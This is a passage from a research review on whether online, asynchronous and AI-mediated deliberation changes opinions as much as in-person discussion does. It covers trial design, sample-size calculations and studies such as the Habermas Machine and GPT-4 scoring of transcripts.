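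Nesta's argument is more reasonable if differences are measured in standard deviations. On that scale, the trial should have been about as sensitive to differences in attitudes as to differences in enjoyment, so a difference in attitudes much larger than 0.4 standard deviations is unlikely. But if individual changes had a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the whole shift in attitudes was only about 0.5 standard deviations.

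### Ceilings, few questions and averages

A rating scale can hide a difference when most people choose the top answer. Nesta's score for the quality of discussion averaged 4.76 out of 5. If the two formats had equal numbers of participants, the largest possible gap between them was 0.48 points, with one format scoring 5 and the other 4.52. Someone who thought the discussion was good and someone who thought it was the best they had ever had may both have given it a 5. The enjoyment scores were also near the top, so the true gap in enjoyment may be larger than half a point.

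Ceilings also limit how much opinion change a scale can record. A person who starts at 4 on a five-point scale can rise by only one point, however persuasive the discussion. In the Magic Notes pilot, 46 per cent of participants trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly at the start, which Nesta describes as relatively high. Harder questions and longer scales would leave more room for the formats to differ.

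The number of questions also matters. Grönlund and colleagues consider their ten-statement index of attitudes to fuel taxation more reliable than single statements, because odd wording in one question affects the result less when there are many. Yet the published comparison of the three Finnish formats uses four statements, and Nesta's uses five measures. Goyal and colleagues had 71 opinion questions from Meta's forum on the metaverse.

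Averaging many questions can hide differences that point in opposite directions. In Finland, the automated groups moved one point less than the Zoom groups on fuel prices but slightly more on both drug initiatives, so their average shifts differed by only a quarter of a point. Averaging over people can also hide opposite shifts, so an equivalence trial should also test gross change, spread and opinion mixing.

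### Who turns up and who stays

Online and in-person events can produce different results even if format makes no difference to any individual. Suppose deliberation in either format moves undecided people by 1 point and people with firm views by 0.2 points. If 70 per cent of those who travel to a meeting have firm views, the average shift there will be 0.44 points. If 40 per cent of those who join online have firm views, the average shift will be 0.68 points. The gap of 0.24 points comes entirely from who took part. If the proportions were reversed, the difference in who took part could hide a real advantage for one format.

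Random assignment prevents differences between the online and in-person samples only if people agree to take part before they know their format. Nesta paid Magic Notes participants £70 to attend online and £90 to attend in person, with the higher amount covering travel. It assigned them to sessions at random after they had said when they were available. If people knew which sessions were online when they gave their availability, they partly chose their own format. Five of the 18 groups consisted of people receiving social care, so an uneven split of those groups between formats would also have made the samples differ.

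People can also drop out after assignment. NatCen, the British research organisation that ran the first Deliberative Poll, estimates in *Where are we now and what next for online deliberative methods?* that it loses as many as 35 to 40 per cent of participants online, compared with 20 per cent face to face. The estimate comes from NatCen's own projects, not a controlled comparison, but it fits Gelauff and colleagues' observation that online attendance is more volatile.

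A gap of that size could noticeably distort a trial. Suppose researchers assign 100 similar people to each format, and 80 finish in person but only 62 finish online. Suppose the 18 people who would finish in person but drop out online don't change their minds in either format. If the other 62 move by 0.50 points in both formats, the average change among those who finish will be 0.50 online but only 0.39 in person. Drop-out alone would make online deliberation look more persuasive. If online deliberation were really less persuasive, drop-out could hide the difference and make the formats look equivalent.

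Grönlund and colleagues invited more people to the Finnish study than they needed because some always cancel. If any people cancelled after learning their format, the groups could have become less alike. The Stanford platform's records list 29 more people in the automated groups than the Finnish report does, but some of these may be duplicates. Gelauff and colleagues note that one person can appear under several usernames after switching devices or mistyping an email address.

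### A trial that could settle the question

Researchers would need to recruit people willing to attend in either format before assigning them at random. They should survey everyone they assigned, including people who didn't attend, and compare the groups as assigned. Non-attendance can make two formats seem equivalent, because people who miss an event look much the same whichever event they missed. The researchers should also report results for those who attended. The trial also needs a control group.

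The sample size depends mainly on the margin. The table gives the approximate total sample needed for an 80 per cent chance of demonstrating equivalence if the formats really are identical, assuming groups of ten and an ICC of 0.05.

| Margin | If individual changes have a standard deviation of 0.8 | If they have a standard deviation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 points | 800 people in 80 groups | 320 people in 32 groups |
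| 0.10 points | 3,200 people in 320 groups | 1,240 people in 124 groups |

Halving the margin requires four times as many people. Adding groups also helps more than enlarging them. Doubling the number of Nesta's workshops would raise the effective sample from 209 to about 418, while doubling the size of each workshop would raise it to only about 324.

The main obstacle would be the in-person half, which would need 1,600 people in the strictest case in the table, about three times as many as met in Dallas. Researchers could reduce the cost by putting more people in the cheaper online format. With three online participants for every one in person, they would need about 1,060 people in person and 3,180 online.

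The Finnish results suggest that the effect of format depends on the subject, so the trial should cover several subjects, with perhaps ten opinion questions on each. But equivalence is harder to demonstrate on every subject than on one. If the trial has an 80 per cent chance of demonstrating equivalence on each of four subjects, and the results are independent, it has only a 41 per cent chance of doing so on all four.

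Finally, the researchers should repeat the survey after several months and again after a year, using the same margin. In Dallas, opinions had moved considerably back towards their starting point after ten months, and this reversal might be faster after one format than after the other. If 30 per cent of participants didn't answer the last survey, a trial that needed 3,200 answers would have to start with about 4,600 people.

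## Live discussion compared with discussion spread over time

A message board could host the thousands of people a precise trial needs without requiring them all to be free at the same time. In *Measuring the deliberative quality of an online experimental mini-public*, Smith, Wales and colleagues (2009) expected public authorities to prefer this format to live voice discussion because it makes fewer demands on people's time and runs on familiar software. But most of the evidence on opinion change comes from live discussions.

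### Delay, writing and the lack of a fixed group

People on a message board usually wait hours for a reply, type instead of speaking, and come and go instead of meeting as a fixed group. Any of these differences could affect how much their opinions change.

Asynchronous discussion gives people more time to think, but also more time to forget what they read. Moderators have less control because nobody knows who will post next or when.

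*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* tested how extra thinking time before a live discussion affects opinion change. In the experiment, 1,173 Americans read about a policy, spent seven minutes on a task and then discussed the policy by live text chat in groups of three. The task was to answer a chatbot's questions about their own views, reflect in writing without the chatbot, or watch an unrelated video. Ignoring direction, opinions moved by an average of 0.73, 0.76 and 0.79 points respectively on a seven-point scale from start to finish. People who used the chatbot moved earlier, shifting by 0.42 points before the discussion and 0.55 during it, compared with 0.24 and 0.70 for those who watched the video.

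This suggests that time to think may make opinions change sooner without making them change more, though seven minutes of reflection is weak evidence about the effect of a week. The 0.24-point change after an unrelated video is probably mostly due to people answering inconsistently. Reflection alone may also harden opinions. Before the discussion, people who had reflected in writing held slightly more extreme views than those who had watched the video.

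Writing slows a discussion down. Davies and Chandler cite research in which groups working by computer took four to ten times as long to finish a task as groups meeting in person, so an hour of typing may contain far fewer arguments than an hour of talk. They also cite experiments in which text chat drew out more minority opinions than live speech did. Written discussion could therefore change opinions more or less than spoken discussion, since it is slower but may include more dissent.

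The lack of a fixed group probably matters most for who takes part. On a video call with ten people, everyone hears the same arguments and notices if someone leaves. On an open forum, two participants may read different threads, and either can leave unnoticed. Participants feel less pressure to agree with the group, but they are also less likely to hear a good reply to their own arguments. A message board can also have a fixed group. In the Community Forum trial, the same twelve people met in person and used a board between meetings.

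### Direct comparisons

*Online vs. Face-to-Face Deliberation on the Global Warming and Stem Cell Issues*, a conference paper by Cindy Boyles Tucey presented in San Francisco in April 2010, comes closest to isolating the effect of delay. Participants deliberated in person, live online, or in an online forum over 24 hours. Both online formats probably used text, in which case the main difference between them was the delay.

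According to Davies and Chandler, online participants expressed a wider range of views than in-person participants and were less inclined to follow their group's most popular opinion. Participation was also more equal online, especially in the 24-hour forum. But the in-person discussions were of higher quality and people enjoyed them more. The 24-hour forum was less interactive than the live one, with more repetition and more statements of position that did not respond to anyone.

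These results all describe how people behaved during the discussions. Davies and Chandler's summary doesn't give the number of participants or any result for opinion change. People who conform less in what they say might also move less towards the group's view, but they could just as easily argue against the majority and change their minds later. A forum that closes after 24 hours also leaves people little time to forget the arguments or lose interest.

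In the Community Forum trial, by contrast, participants contributed less equally on the message board than in person, perhaps because the board stayed open for a week and enthusiasts had more opportunity to dominate it.

Davies and Chandler also describe three forums that the Dutch city of Hoogeveen ran in 2001 and 2002. Posts averaged 179 words in the asynchronous forum and 30 and 46 words in the two live ones. The asynchronous forum had more replies but also more verbal attacks, and participants in the live forums seemed to understand one another slightly better. Participants were not randomly assigned to the forums, so the differences may reflect who chose each one.

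Other comparisons provide little evidence about the effect of timing alone. Talpin and Wojcik (2010), in *Deliberating Environmental Policy Issues*, asked whether people learn more about climate change in online forums or face to face, but these formats differ in place and medium as well as timing. The PICOLA project compared live online discussion with meetings in person and then explored asynchronous discussion. Perrault and Zhang (2019), in *Effects of Moderation and Opinion Heterogeneity on Attitude towards the Online Deliberation Experience*, note that the project's team never formally published the results of the deliberation. Neither their survey of earlier work nor Davies and Chandler's review describes a large randomised trial that compares opinion change in live and delayed discussion.

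### A British forum with 6,009 people

Smith and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, but without a live group. They recruited 6,009 members of a British survey panel and randomly assigned about a third of them to a moderated message board. This group discussed antisocial behaviour by young people and relations between communities for ten days each, with new threads every two days. Another third saw the same information and could post, but not see anyone else's posts. The rest only answered the surveys.

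| Group | Assigned | Completed the survey | Logged in | Posted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion | 2,004 | 1,409 | 1,073 | 526 |
| Information, with other people's posts hidden | 2,003 | 1,305 | 1,216 | 643 |
| Surveys only | 2,002 | 1,622 | – | – |

Only 26 per cent of the people assigned to the discussion posted. The figure was 32 per cent among those who could not see other people's posts, so seeing them does not seem to have encouraged people to write. Women, older people and those interested in politics were more likely to post, but frequent internet users were not significantly more likely to do so.

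The early results cover questions about antisocial behaviour. Smith and colleagues found no systematic effect on opinions across everyone assigned to a group. On the nine policy questions, the discussion group differed from the survey-only group by an average of 0.049, ignoring direction, which is close to the average of about 0.048 expected from chance alone, based on the published standard errors.

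The estimates for people who posted were much larger, averaging 0.403, compared with about 0.18 expected by chance. For instance, posters moved away from harsh legal punishment and towards providing better role models. But posters are unusual, and nobody knows which members of the survey-only group would have posted if given a forum, so Smith and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate this.

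There is a simple way to check the model's results. If $p$ is the share of people who posted, the effect on everyone assigned to the forum is

$$E_{all} = p\,E_{posters} + (1-p)\,E_{others}$$

The method assumes that the forum had no effect on people who did not post, so $E_{others}$ is zero and $E_{posters}$ should equal $E_{all}/p$. On harsh punishment, that gives 0.101/0.26, or about 0.39, but the model's estimate is 0.917. On providing more activities for young people, the overall effect was −0.001, so the effect on posters should be almost zero, but the model's estimate is 0.622.

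Missing survey answers don't obviously explain these gaps. Posters probably made up more than 26 per cent of the people who completed the survey, which would make the simple estimates smaller still. The large effects therefore seem to depend heavily on how the model predicts who would have posted. The assumption about non-posters is also doubtful, because about half of those who logged in never posted but may have read others' posts.

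The published version, *Taking political engagement online* (Smith, John and Sturgis, 2013), is more cautious. It reports "modest shifts" among people who contributed, and describes these contributors as a small, self-selecting minority who made little use of the background information.

### Moderation and opinion mix in Singapore

Perrault and Zhang's experiment kept people involved for longer, partly by paying them. The researchers surveyed 2,006 Singaporeans about population policy and sent more than 1,200 invitations to those willing to join an online discussion, and 510 people logged in at least once. The discussion lasted three weeks, with one week each on the low birth rate, foreign workers and the integration of new citizens.

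The researchers divided the participants among six forums, one for each combination of two levels of moderation and three mixes of opinion. In the lightly moderated forums, a moderator posted the opening messages, removed duplicates and hid offensive posts. In the heavily moderated forums, moderators also welcomed each participant individually and spent at least two hours a day on tasks such as updating a map of the best contributions.

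People in the lightly moderated forums thought more highly of what others said and were more likely to consider public deliberation a legitimate way to make policy. They also rated the process slightly fairer, though the difference was not significant at the 5 per cent level. The effects were small, with moderation explaining about 1 per cent of the variation in each rating.

They may also have had little to do with moderation. The analysis treats participants as independent, but there were only three forums at each level, and one person moderated all three of the lightly moderated forums. One of those forums produced 2,162 of the 6,508 posts, so an unusually lively group could have influenced the result.

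The result contrasts with that of the Finnish trial, where participants rated human moderation as fairer than automated moderation. But the Finnish moderators guided live conversations, while those in Singapore decided how to display and organise people's posts. Davies and Chandler cite an experiment with Korean voters in which a moderator reduced the number of posts but made participants more likely to read one another's.

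The mix of opinions made more difference. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating for the legitimacy of deliberation was 3.84 in forums where most people agreed with existing policies, 3.77 in mixed forums and 3.54 where most people disagreed. Ratings of fairness followed the same order. However, two-thirds of the members of the lowest-rated forums were critics of government policy, who might have given an official-looking exercise low ratings in any forum. The results therefore do not show that being surrounded by critics makes people think less of deliberation. A fairer test would compare people with the same initial opinions in different forums.

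Perrault and Zhang asked essentially the same policy questions before and after the discussions, but their paper reports only what participants thought of the process. It therefore gives no results on whether moderation or the mix of opinions affected how much people changed their minds.

The activity records show that participation was uneven, even though people were paid. Participants received 50 Singapore dollars and could earn up to 30 more by collecting points. They wrote an average of 12 posts each, but at least one person wrote more than 300. The points system might have discouraged unpopular opinions, since participants gained five points for each like on their posts and lost five for each dislike. They gave an average of 42 likes and two dislikes each.

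### Statements written by an AI mediator

Some written formats remove direct conversation altogether. The best known is the Habermas Machine, a system of language models that tries to find common ground in a group. Google DeepMind researchers published experiments with it in 2024, involving more than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe how it works and discuss its limits, but do not add a new experiment. The procedure has five steps:

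1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One model drafts many possible group statements. Another predicts how each person would rank them, and the system combines the predicted rankings as if it were counting votes.
3. Participants rank the leading statements and write criticisms of the winner.
4. The system drafts revised statements in the same way, and participants rank those.
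5. Participants choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The mediated process differs from a live discussion mainly because people encounter one another's views only through the mediator's statements. It takes about 15 minutes per question, so delay does not explain the difference.

The 2024 experiments compared the AI system's statements with ones that human mediators wrote for the same kind of group. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56 per cent of participants preferred the AI's statements. Tessler and colleagues report that groups were also less divided afterwards. In a sample chosen to represent the British population, separate groups moved in the same direction on some topics.

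The shared direction is encouraging, because random answering would not produce it. But a comparison with human mediators cannot show whether the same people would have moved further, or in another direction, by talking to each other. People can also endorse a statement without changing their minds, as when two people who disagree about the voting age both approve a carefully worded compromise.

Unlike a Deliberative Poll, the Habermas Machine also aims for agreement, by searching for wording that most participants will accept. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites Volpe's objection that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together, and that Habermas himself did not argue that deliberation should aim for it.

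Participants saw the AI's statements as more impartial than those of human mediators. Cohen and Kugelberg (2025), in *AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes*, argue that this trust may rest on a misunderstanding, because the system's designers had to choose how to tune the models and combine the rankings. If people give a statement extra weight because they think a neutral machine wrote it, some of the opinion change comes from the mediator's apparent authority. Researchers could test this by showing different groups the same statement and telling only some of them that an AI wrote it.

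Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that people who never meet may build less trust and empathy, though they may also express unpopular views more freely. Their experiments had groups of up to five, but they suggest that the method could reach 1,000 people by dividing them into 100 groups of ten and then combining the groups' statements in two further rounds. Most participants would then see most of the others' arguments only as summaries of summaries.

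### Experiments on deliberation.io

Pei, Enríquez and colleagues developed deliberation.io, an open-source platform on which researchers can combine different kinds of discussion and AI assistance. *Beyond argumentation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, describes two preregistered experiments run on the platform, with 5,000 participants in total. In both, some participants had a dialogue with an AI that prompted them to give arguments for their position.

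The first experiment in *Beyond argumentation* was about restricting access to guns on mental health grounds. People with extreme positions became significantly more moderate after the dialogue than after reflective writing, using an AI that helped them regulate their emotions, or using an AI that corrected their grammar. The second experiment covered abortion, handguns and voter identification, and compared the dialogue only with grammar correction. Participants with extreme positions again became more moderate, most of all on abortion, and they donated more across party lines. Only some of the effects remained after a month.

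The comparison with grammar correction is useful because the usual softening of extreme answers should affect both groups equally. Both groups also used an AI, so the novelty of using one can't explain the difference. The comparison with reflective writing is less clear. If writing alone makes people slightly more extreme, as in the experiment with three-person chats, the dialogue would look more moderating than it was.

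Another paper from the same lab, *Beyond Moderation*, is closer to group deliberation. Between rounds of online discussion, an AI wrote possible consensus statements for participants to vote on and suggested what to discuss next. Participants preferred the resulting conversations and outcomes, especially those who had started with extreme views. As with the Habermas Machine, liking an outcome is weaker evidence than a change of opinion between two surveys.

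### How far the findings on live video carry over

The live video polls differ from these written formats in so many ways that a result from one format is only a rough guide to results in another.

| Format | Delay | Medium | Contact between participants | Opinion change compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford platform | None | Video | Fixed small group | People who only answered surveys |
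| British forum | Hours or days | Text | Open forum | People who only answered surveys |
| Singapore forums | Hours or days | Text | One of six forums | Not reported |
| Habermas Machine | Minutes | Text | Only through the mediator's statements | Human mediators |
| AI dialogue on deliberation.io | None | Text | None during the dialogue | Grammar correction and other tasks |

Findings from live video discussions probably carry over best to live text chat in small groups, where people still hear out the same few others in a single session. Even for this format, Min's small experiment is weak evidence that text and speech have similar effects.

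Open forums probably don't shift opinion as much as live polls do. In the British forum, only 40 per cent of those who posted in the discussion group ever opened the supporting material. If the booklet and the experts produce much of the change in a live poll, a forum whose members skip the reading can't be expected to match it.

However, the British trial's finding of no overall effect does not prove that forum discussions are less persuasive than live ones. That result covers everyone assigned to the forum, while most live polls report only on people who attended and answered both surveys. If a video discussion moved attendees by one point but only a quarter of the people invited attended, the average shift across everyone invited would be 0.25 points. To compare the two formats, researchers would have to count people the same way in both.

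Researchers need to test AI-mediated formats separately against live discussion, since these formats may change opinions in other ways. A person who becomes more moderate after answering an AI's questions has not had to respond to anyone who disagrees, and someone who approves a group statement may not have changed position.

Testing the effect of delay would be fairly easy. Researchers could give groups of ten the same booklet and randomly assign each group to a live text chat or a private message board that stays open for a week. Adding a board for recorded voice messages would show the effect of writing, and adding an open forum would show the effect of having no fixed group.

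## Reasoning quality in transcripts and participant ratings

Suppose a video group and a group meeting in a hotel both move one point towards a proposal. In one group, people give reasons and answer objections. In the other, the first two speakers are in favour and everyone else goes along. Surveys before and after would show the same opinion change in both groups. To detect the difference in reasoning, researchers have to examine what people said, usually by scoring transcripts.

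### How researchers score a transcript

Steenbergen and colleagues published the widely used Discourse Quality Index in 2003 for parliamentary debates. It covers how openly people can take part, how well they justify their demands, whether they consider the common good, how much respect they show and how constructive they are.

*The Role of Persuasion in Deliberative Opinion Change* (Westwood, 2015) applied the justification part of the index to an online Deliberative Poll from 2004. Three coders scored each statement from 0 (no justification) to 3 (sophisticated justification), and the majority decided the score. Their agreement was 0.83 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. To measure engagement, they also recorded whom each speaker addressed, whether by name or with a phrase such as "the last speaker".

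Human coding is slow and expensive, so *Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model* (Gelauff, Dindukurthi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether GPT-4 could do it. The model received a statement from the Stanford platform and everything people had already said on that agenda item, then rated the statement on four qualities from 1 to 5. Eight research assistants rated the same 30 statements.

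| Quality | What raters looked for | Agreement among humans | GPT-4's average minus the humans' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justification | Examples or anecdotes that support the point | 0.52 | −0.64 |
| Novelty | New ideas, perspectives or solutions | 0.45 | −0.42 |
| Engagement | Building on earlier statements and the proposal | 0.61 | +0.24 |
| Potential | Points likely to improve the rest of the discussion | 0.50 | +0.31 |

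The agreement figure compares the raters' disagreement with what random answers would produce:

$$r = 1 - \frac{\text{average variance of the ratings}}{2}$$

The 2 is the variance of ratings picked at random from a five-point scale. A value of 0.45 means that ratings of the same statement typically had a standard deviation of about one point, which is large for a scale with only five points.

GPT-4's ratings were usually closer than any single assistant's to the average of the other assistants' ratings. Pairs of assistants did better than the model on justification, and groups of three did better on all four qualities. The model is a reasonable substitute for one research assistant and costs less than $4 for a 45-minute discussion. But these comparisons only measure agreement with people from the same laboratory, so they don't show whether the model or the assistants can recognise good reasoning.

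The gaps in the last column could distort comparisons between formats. If people scored the in-person transcripts and GPT-4 scored the online ones, the online discussions would seem 0.64 points worse on justification even if they were equally good. The four qualities also leave out respect, which participants say differs between formats.

### Disagreement in chat and in person

Stromer-Galley, Bryant and Bimber (2015), in *Context and Medium Matter*, examined how people disagree in person and in live text chat. They randomly assigned 70 students at a university on the American west coast to ten groups of seven. Five groups met around a conference table, and five chatted from computers spread around a large lab. Each group discussed clean air policy and police searches, for an average of 93 minutes in total. Recording problems left four groups of each kind to analyse.

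The researchers read the transcripts closely to see how disagreements began, how bluntly people expressed them and how long they lasted. They called a disagreement "polite" if the speaker softened it with a phrase such as "I agree, but", and "bold" if the speaker simply said "no" or "you're wrong".

Online disagreements were rarer, milder and shorter. One in-person group produced 40 bold disagreements and another produced 18, while the highest number in any chat group was 14. However, the chat groups swore more and came closer to personal attacks.

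The main reason seems to be that several conversations ran at once in the chat. In one group, a student wrote "I don't think that's true" when he could have been answering any of at least three recent messages, and nobody asked which one he meant. Two chat groups also took votes to find out what everyone thought. One of them spent 28 per cent of its turns on voting and often moved on without discussing differences of opinion.

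There were only four groups of each kind, so a few argumentative students could account for much of the gap in bold disagreements. In Min's experiment, which used similar students and a similar lab, the chat groups instead seemed to argue more heatedly. Neither study counted disagreements with a tested coding scheme.

Experiments with a planted dissenter avoid part of this problem, because every group has something to disagree about. In *Online Social Regulation*, Roos, Koudenburg and Postmes had 32 groups of three discuss controversial topics both by text chat and in person, with an actor who expressed right-wing views. In the chat, participants responded to one another less and felt ignored by the others, which fits the account of disagreements that nobody took up.

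These findings apply to free-flowing text chat. On the Stanford platform, only one person usually speaks at a time, so it should be easier to tell what a speaker is objecting to, although the speaking queue can delay replies.

### Opinion mixing in Meta's forums

Goyal and colleagues used the two Meta Community Forums to test whether deliberation changes the order of people's opinions relative to one another, as well as the average opinion. They measured this mixing with Kendall's tau, where $(1-\tau)/2$ is the share of pairs of people whose order reversed.

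| | 2022, deliberators | 2022, controls | 2023, deliberators | 2023, controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6,342 | 6,101 | 1,529 | 1,094 |
| Median tau | 0.248 | 0.296 | 0.327 | 0.385 |
| Pairs in reversed order | 37.6% | 35.2% | 33.7% | 30.8% |
| Questions on which opinions spread out | 39% | 3% | 9% | 2% |
| Median softening | 0.591 | 0.582 | 0.564 | 0.526 |

Tau was lower among deliberators on 69 of 71 questions in 2022 and on 41 of 44 in 2023. The same people answered all the questions, so the results are not independent. Still, with more than 6,000 people in each group, the typical gap in 2022 would be unlikely to arise by chance even on a single question.

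However, the effect is small. Over a third of pairs changed places among deliberators, but judging by the control group, more than nine in ten of these reversals would have been expected even without the discussions. Without a control group, researchers could have attributed nearly all of them to deliberation.

Opinion mixing also doesn't prove that people reconsidered. If the discussions left some participants less certain, their second answers might be more random, which would lower tau. Many of the pairs are people from different countries. If Brazilians moved up and Germans moved down, tau could fall even if the order within each country stayed the same.

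The results on the spread of opinions are clearer. The controls' opinions drew slightly closer together on nearly every question, while the 2022 deliberators' opinions moved further apart on 28 of the 71 questions. Deliberation can evidently increase disagreement on some questions and reduce it on others. People with extreme views softened them slightly more if they deliberated than if they didn't.

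### Which statements go with opinion change

Goyal and colleagues used a third event, Shaping Our Future, to study what in the discussions might change opinions. They chose it because they could match its transcripts to its survey questions. The 617 participants discussed voting reform, climate policy and economic policy on the Stanford platform in the United States in 2021. The event had no control group.

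GPT-4 scored 6,232 statements for justification and novelty, using the same definitions as in the test with research assistants. A newer model, GPT-4o, scored each statement's stance as 0 (against the proposal), 1 (neutral) or 2 (in favour). People found stance surprisingly hard to judge. When four graduate students scored 40 statements, all four agreed on only 15, and alpha was 0.56. In 160 comparisons, GPT-4o and one of the students were each measured against the consensus of the other three. GPT-4o was closer in 36, further away in 10 and equally close in 114.

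The researchers averaged the scores for each agenda item in each room, which gave 460 averages from 116 rooms. They then modelled how far a room's average opinion had shifted on a 0 to 10 scale. Leaving out the smaller terms and the controls for starting opinion, length of discussion and agenda item, the result was

$$\text{shift} = 1.60\,S + 0.47\,(S \times J) - 0.12\,(S \times N)$$

where $S$, $J$ and $N$ are the room's support, justification and novelty scores, each measured from the average.

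For a room where support was half a point above average and justification was average, the model predicts a shift 0.80 points further towards the proposal than in a room with average support. If justification was a full point above average, the predicted difference is 1.04 points. Opinions followed the balance of the discussion, and followed it more closely when people backed up what they said with examples.

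The pattern also held among people who said nothing on an agenda item, on average 28 per cent of participants. For them, a one-point rise in support was associated with a shift of 1.19 points. This makes it less likely that the link arises only because people who had already changed their minds said so in the discussion.

Novelty did not strengthen the link. Perhaps examples make an argument easier to believe, while an argument new to the transcript is often not new to the listeners, who have all read the briefing materials. Measurement error may also explain the result, because human raters agreed least about novelty, and random errors in a score tend to hide its links with other measures.

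These results are too uncertain to conclude that justification matters more than novelty. The 95 per cent interval for novelty's effect on the link runs from about −0.69 to +0.45, so novelty could be almost as important as justification seems to be. The two estimates differ by only about 1.7 standard errors, calculated roughly by treating them as independent. The analysis also treats the 460 averages as independent, although three or five came from each room. Allowing for this clustering could make the result for justification (p = 0.021) non-significant.

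### Who persuaded whom

Westwood studied individuals rather than whole groups. The 2004 poll had 264 participants with usable transcripts, in 15 groups that met by voice in five one-hour sessions. They made 2,332 statements about the issues, including 821 directed at a particular person. About 89 per cent of these 821 statements included some justification, compared with 69 per cent of statements to the whole group.

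Westwood counted how many justified statements each person received from more liberal and more conservative members of the group. Each justified statement from a more liberal member was associated with a liberal shift of 0.21 to 0.34 points on a five-point scale, on all four issues tested. Statements from more conservative members were associated with smaller conservative shifts, of 0.06 to 0.10 points, on three of the four issues.

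Westwood concludes that persuasion causes most of the opinion change, but who received these statements was not randomly assigned. People may direct their best arguments at someone who already sounds unsure, and that person might have changed position anyway. The analysis also counts only justified statements, so it can't separate the effect of a good reason from the effect of being spoken to directly.

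Learning more facts was not clearly linked to opinion change in this poll. In the online foreign policy poll a year earlier, opinion change was closely tied to knowledge. However, Luskin and colleagues measured knowledge by participants' final scores, while Westwood used how much their scores rose.

In *Deliberative Abilities and Influence in a Transnational Deliberative Poll (EuroPolis)*, Gerber, Bächtiger and colleagues (2016) scored in-person discussions from a pan-European poll with an updated version of the Discourse Quality Index. Here too, participants changed their opinions more often when the discussion included rational justification. But working-class participants were less likely to contribute to a high standard of deliberation. If listeners respond to polished reasons, a discussion may give more influence to people with practice in producing them.

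The meaning of "justification" varies somewhat across these studies. Anecdotes can earn high scores on the Stanford measure, while the Discourse Quality Index rates how developed a justification is. A moving story about a flooded house might score 5 on the Stanford measure and much lower on the index.

### More opinion change, weaker discussion

If good reasons were the main cause of opinion change, the groups that moved furthest should have had the best discussions. Baccaro, Bächtiger and Deville (2014), in *Small Differences that Matter*, found the reverse in an in-person experiment in Geneva. In March 2012, 122 students discussed whether foreign residents should have political rights. The researchers left out briefing materials and experts, and varied only how the discussion began:

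- **Position taken:** participants began by stating and justifying their position.
- **No position taken:** they only introduced themselves, without taking a position.
- **Reflection first:** they discussed values, principles and facts for about 40 minutes before taking a position.

| | Position taken | No position taken | Reflection first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross change (0–10 scale) | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
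| Net change | 0.0 | −1.4 | +0.1 |
| Significant gain in knowledge | Yes | No | Yes |
| Contributions with a relevant consideration | 91% | 81% | 81% |
| Empty contributions | 7% | 16% | 15% |

Groups whose members began by only introducing themselves changed their opinions most, learned least and had more empty contributions than groups whose members began by stating their positions. They became less favourable to foreigners' rights, although only 1 per cent of their contributions argued explicitly against extending those rights. Members' opinion changes also depended strongly on what the rest of their group had thought beforehand, which suggests conformity.

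Baccaro and colleagues infer a possible trade-off between opinion change and the quality of deliberation. The evidence is thin, because the study had only four groups for each way of opening the discussion, and the share of positions that people justified did not differ significantly between them. People who have announced a position may also keep it to avoid embarrassment, in which case not changing their minds doesn't show good reasoning.

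The finding is still relevant to the Finnish trial, where opinions changed most at the hotel. That larger shift might reflect better arguments, or more pressure to agree after eating dinner together. Sessions on the Stanford platform and human-moderated Deliberative Polls both begin with introductions, as did the Geneva groups that changed most. Poll participants, however, have a booklet and experts to rely on.

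### Do people become more open-minded?

Good discussion might also change how people look for information afterwards. *Can Organized Deliberation Reduce Confirmation Bias?* (Herne, Grönlund and Söderlund, 2025) tested this with 171 members of a mini-public on transport policy in the Finnish city of Turku. Confirmation bias here means choosing information that supports one's view over information that contradicts it. Before and after the event, participants saw headlines about private car use and chose which articles they wanted to read.

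Participants' opinions changed, but their bias in choosing what to read did not fall. People with extreme views on either side were more biased, and deliberation did not weaken that link. The study had no proper control group, so the bias might have grown without the event. The test also measured only reading choices, and someone could listen fairly to opponents in a moderated group but still pick agreeable articles when alone.

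The study shows that opinion change is poor evidence of a lasting change in how people reason. It doesn't compare formats, so it gives no reason to think online or in-person deliberation would do better.

### Prompts and missing arguments

Software can prompt quiet participants to speak during a discussion. Gelauff and colleagues measured the effect of such prompts on the Stanford platform between July 2022 and March 2024, before the fault that stopped the prompts from appearing. Participants requested a turn within 30 seconds after 10.5 per cent of prompts, compared with 6.4 per cent of the times when the software randomly withheld one. GPT-4 scored the resulting statements no lower than those that followed a withheld prompt. But the effect wore off quickly, and a fourth prompt worked no better than no prompt.

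*LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025) reports two experiments run in 2024, with 1,786 and 2,611 people in the United Kingdom. Groups of four or five spent ten minutes discussing by text chat whether healthcare should use AI. In some randomly chosen groups, a bot compared the conversation with a list of arguments drawn from a survey of 66 experts. After two, five and eight minutes, it posted an argument from the list that nobody had mentioned.

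The researchers removed the bot's messages and used GPT-4o to count the different arguments people made. In the first experiment, groups with the bot averaged 16.2 arguments, compared with 14.7 for groups without it. In the second, groups with the bot averaged 16.2 to 17.4, depending on how the researchers labelled it, compared with 15.4 for groups without it. Telling people the bot was an AI made no significant difference.

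The bot supplied three arguments, so an increase of one or two is less impressive. Participants could raise the count by repeating the bot's suggestions, which came from the same list used to count arguments. The researchers give an example in which the bot's message seems to prompt further ideas, but the totals don't measure how often that happened.

These experiments don't show whether the extra arguments changed anyone's mind. The researchers asked for people's views on AI in healthcare before the chat, but the survey afterwards was about their experience of the discussion.

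That second survey shows why participants' ratings cannot replace transcripts as a measure of what happened in a discussion. The bot had no effect on how evenly people contributed, yet in the second experiment people in groups with the bot gave lower ratings for everyone's opportunity to take part and tended to find the discussion less representative. Finnish participants' low fairness ratings for automated moderation may be a similar case. Such ratings still matter for whether people accept a process.

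### Which formats lack transcript evidence

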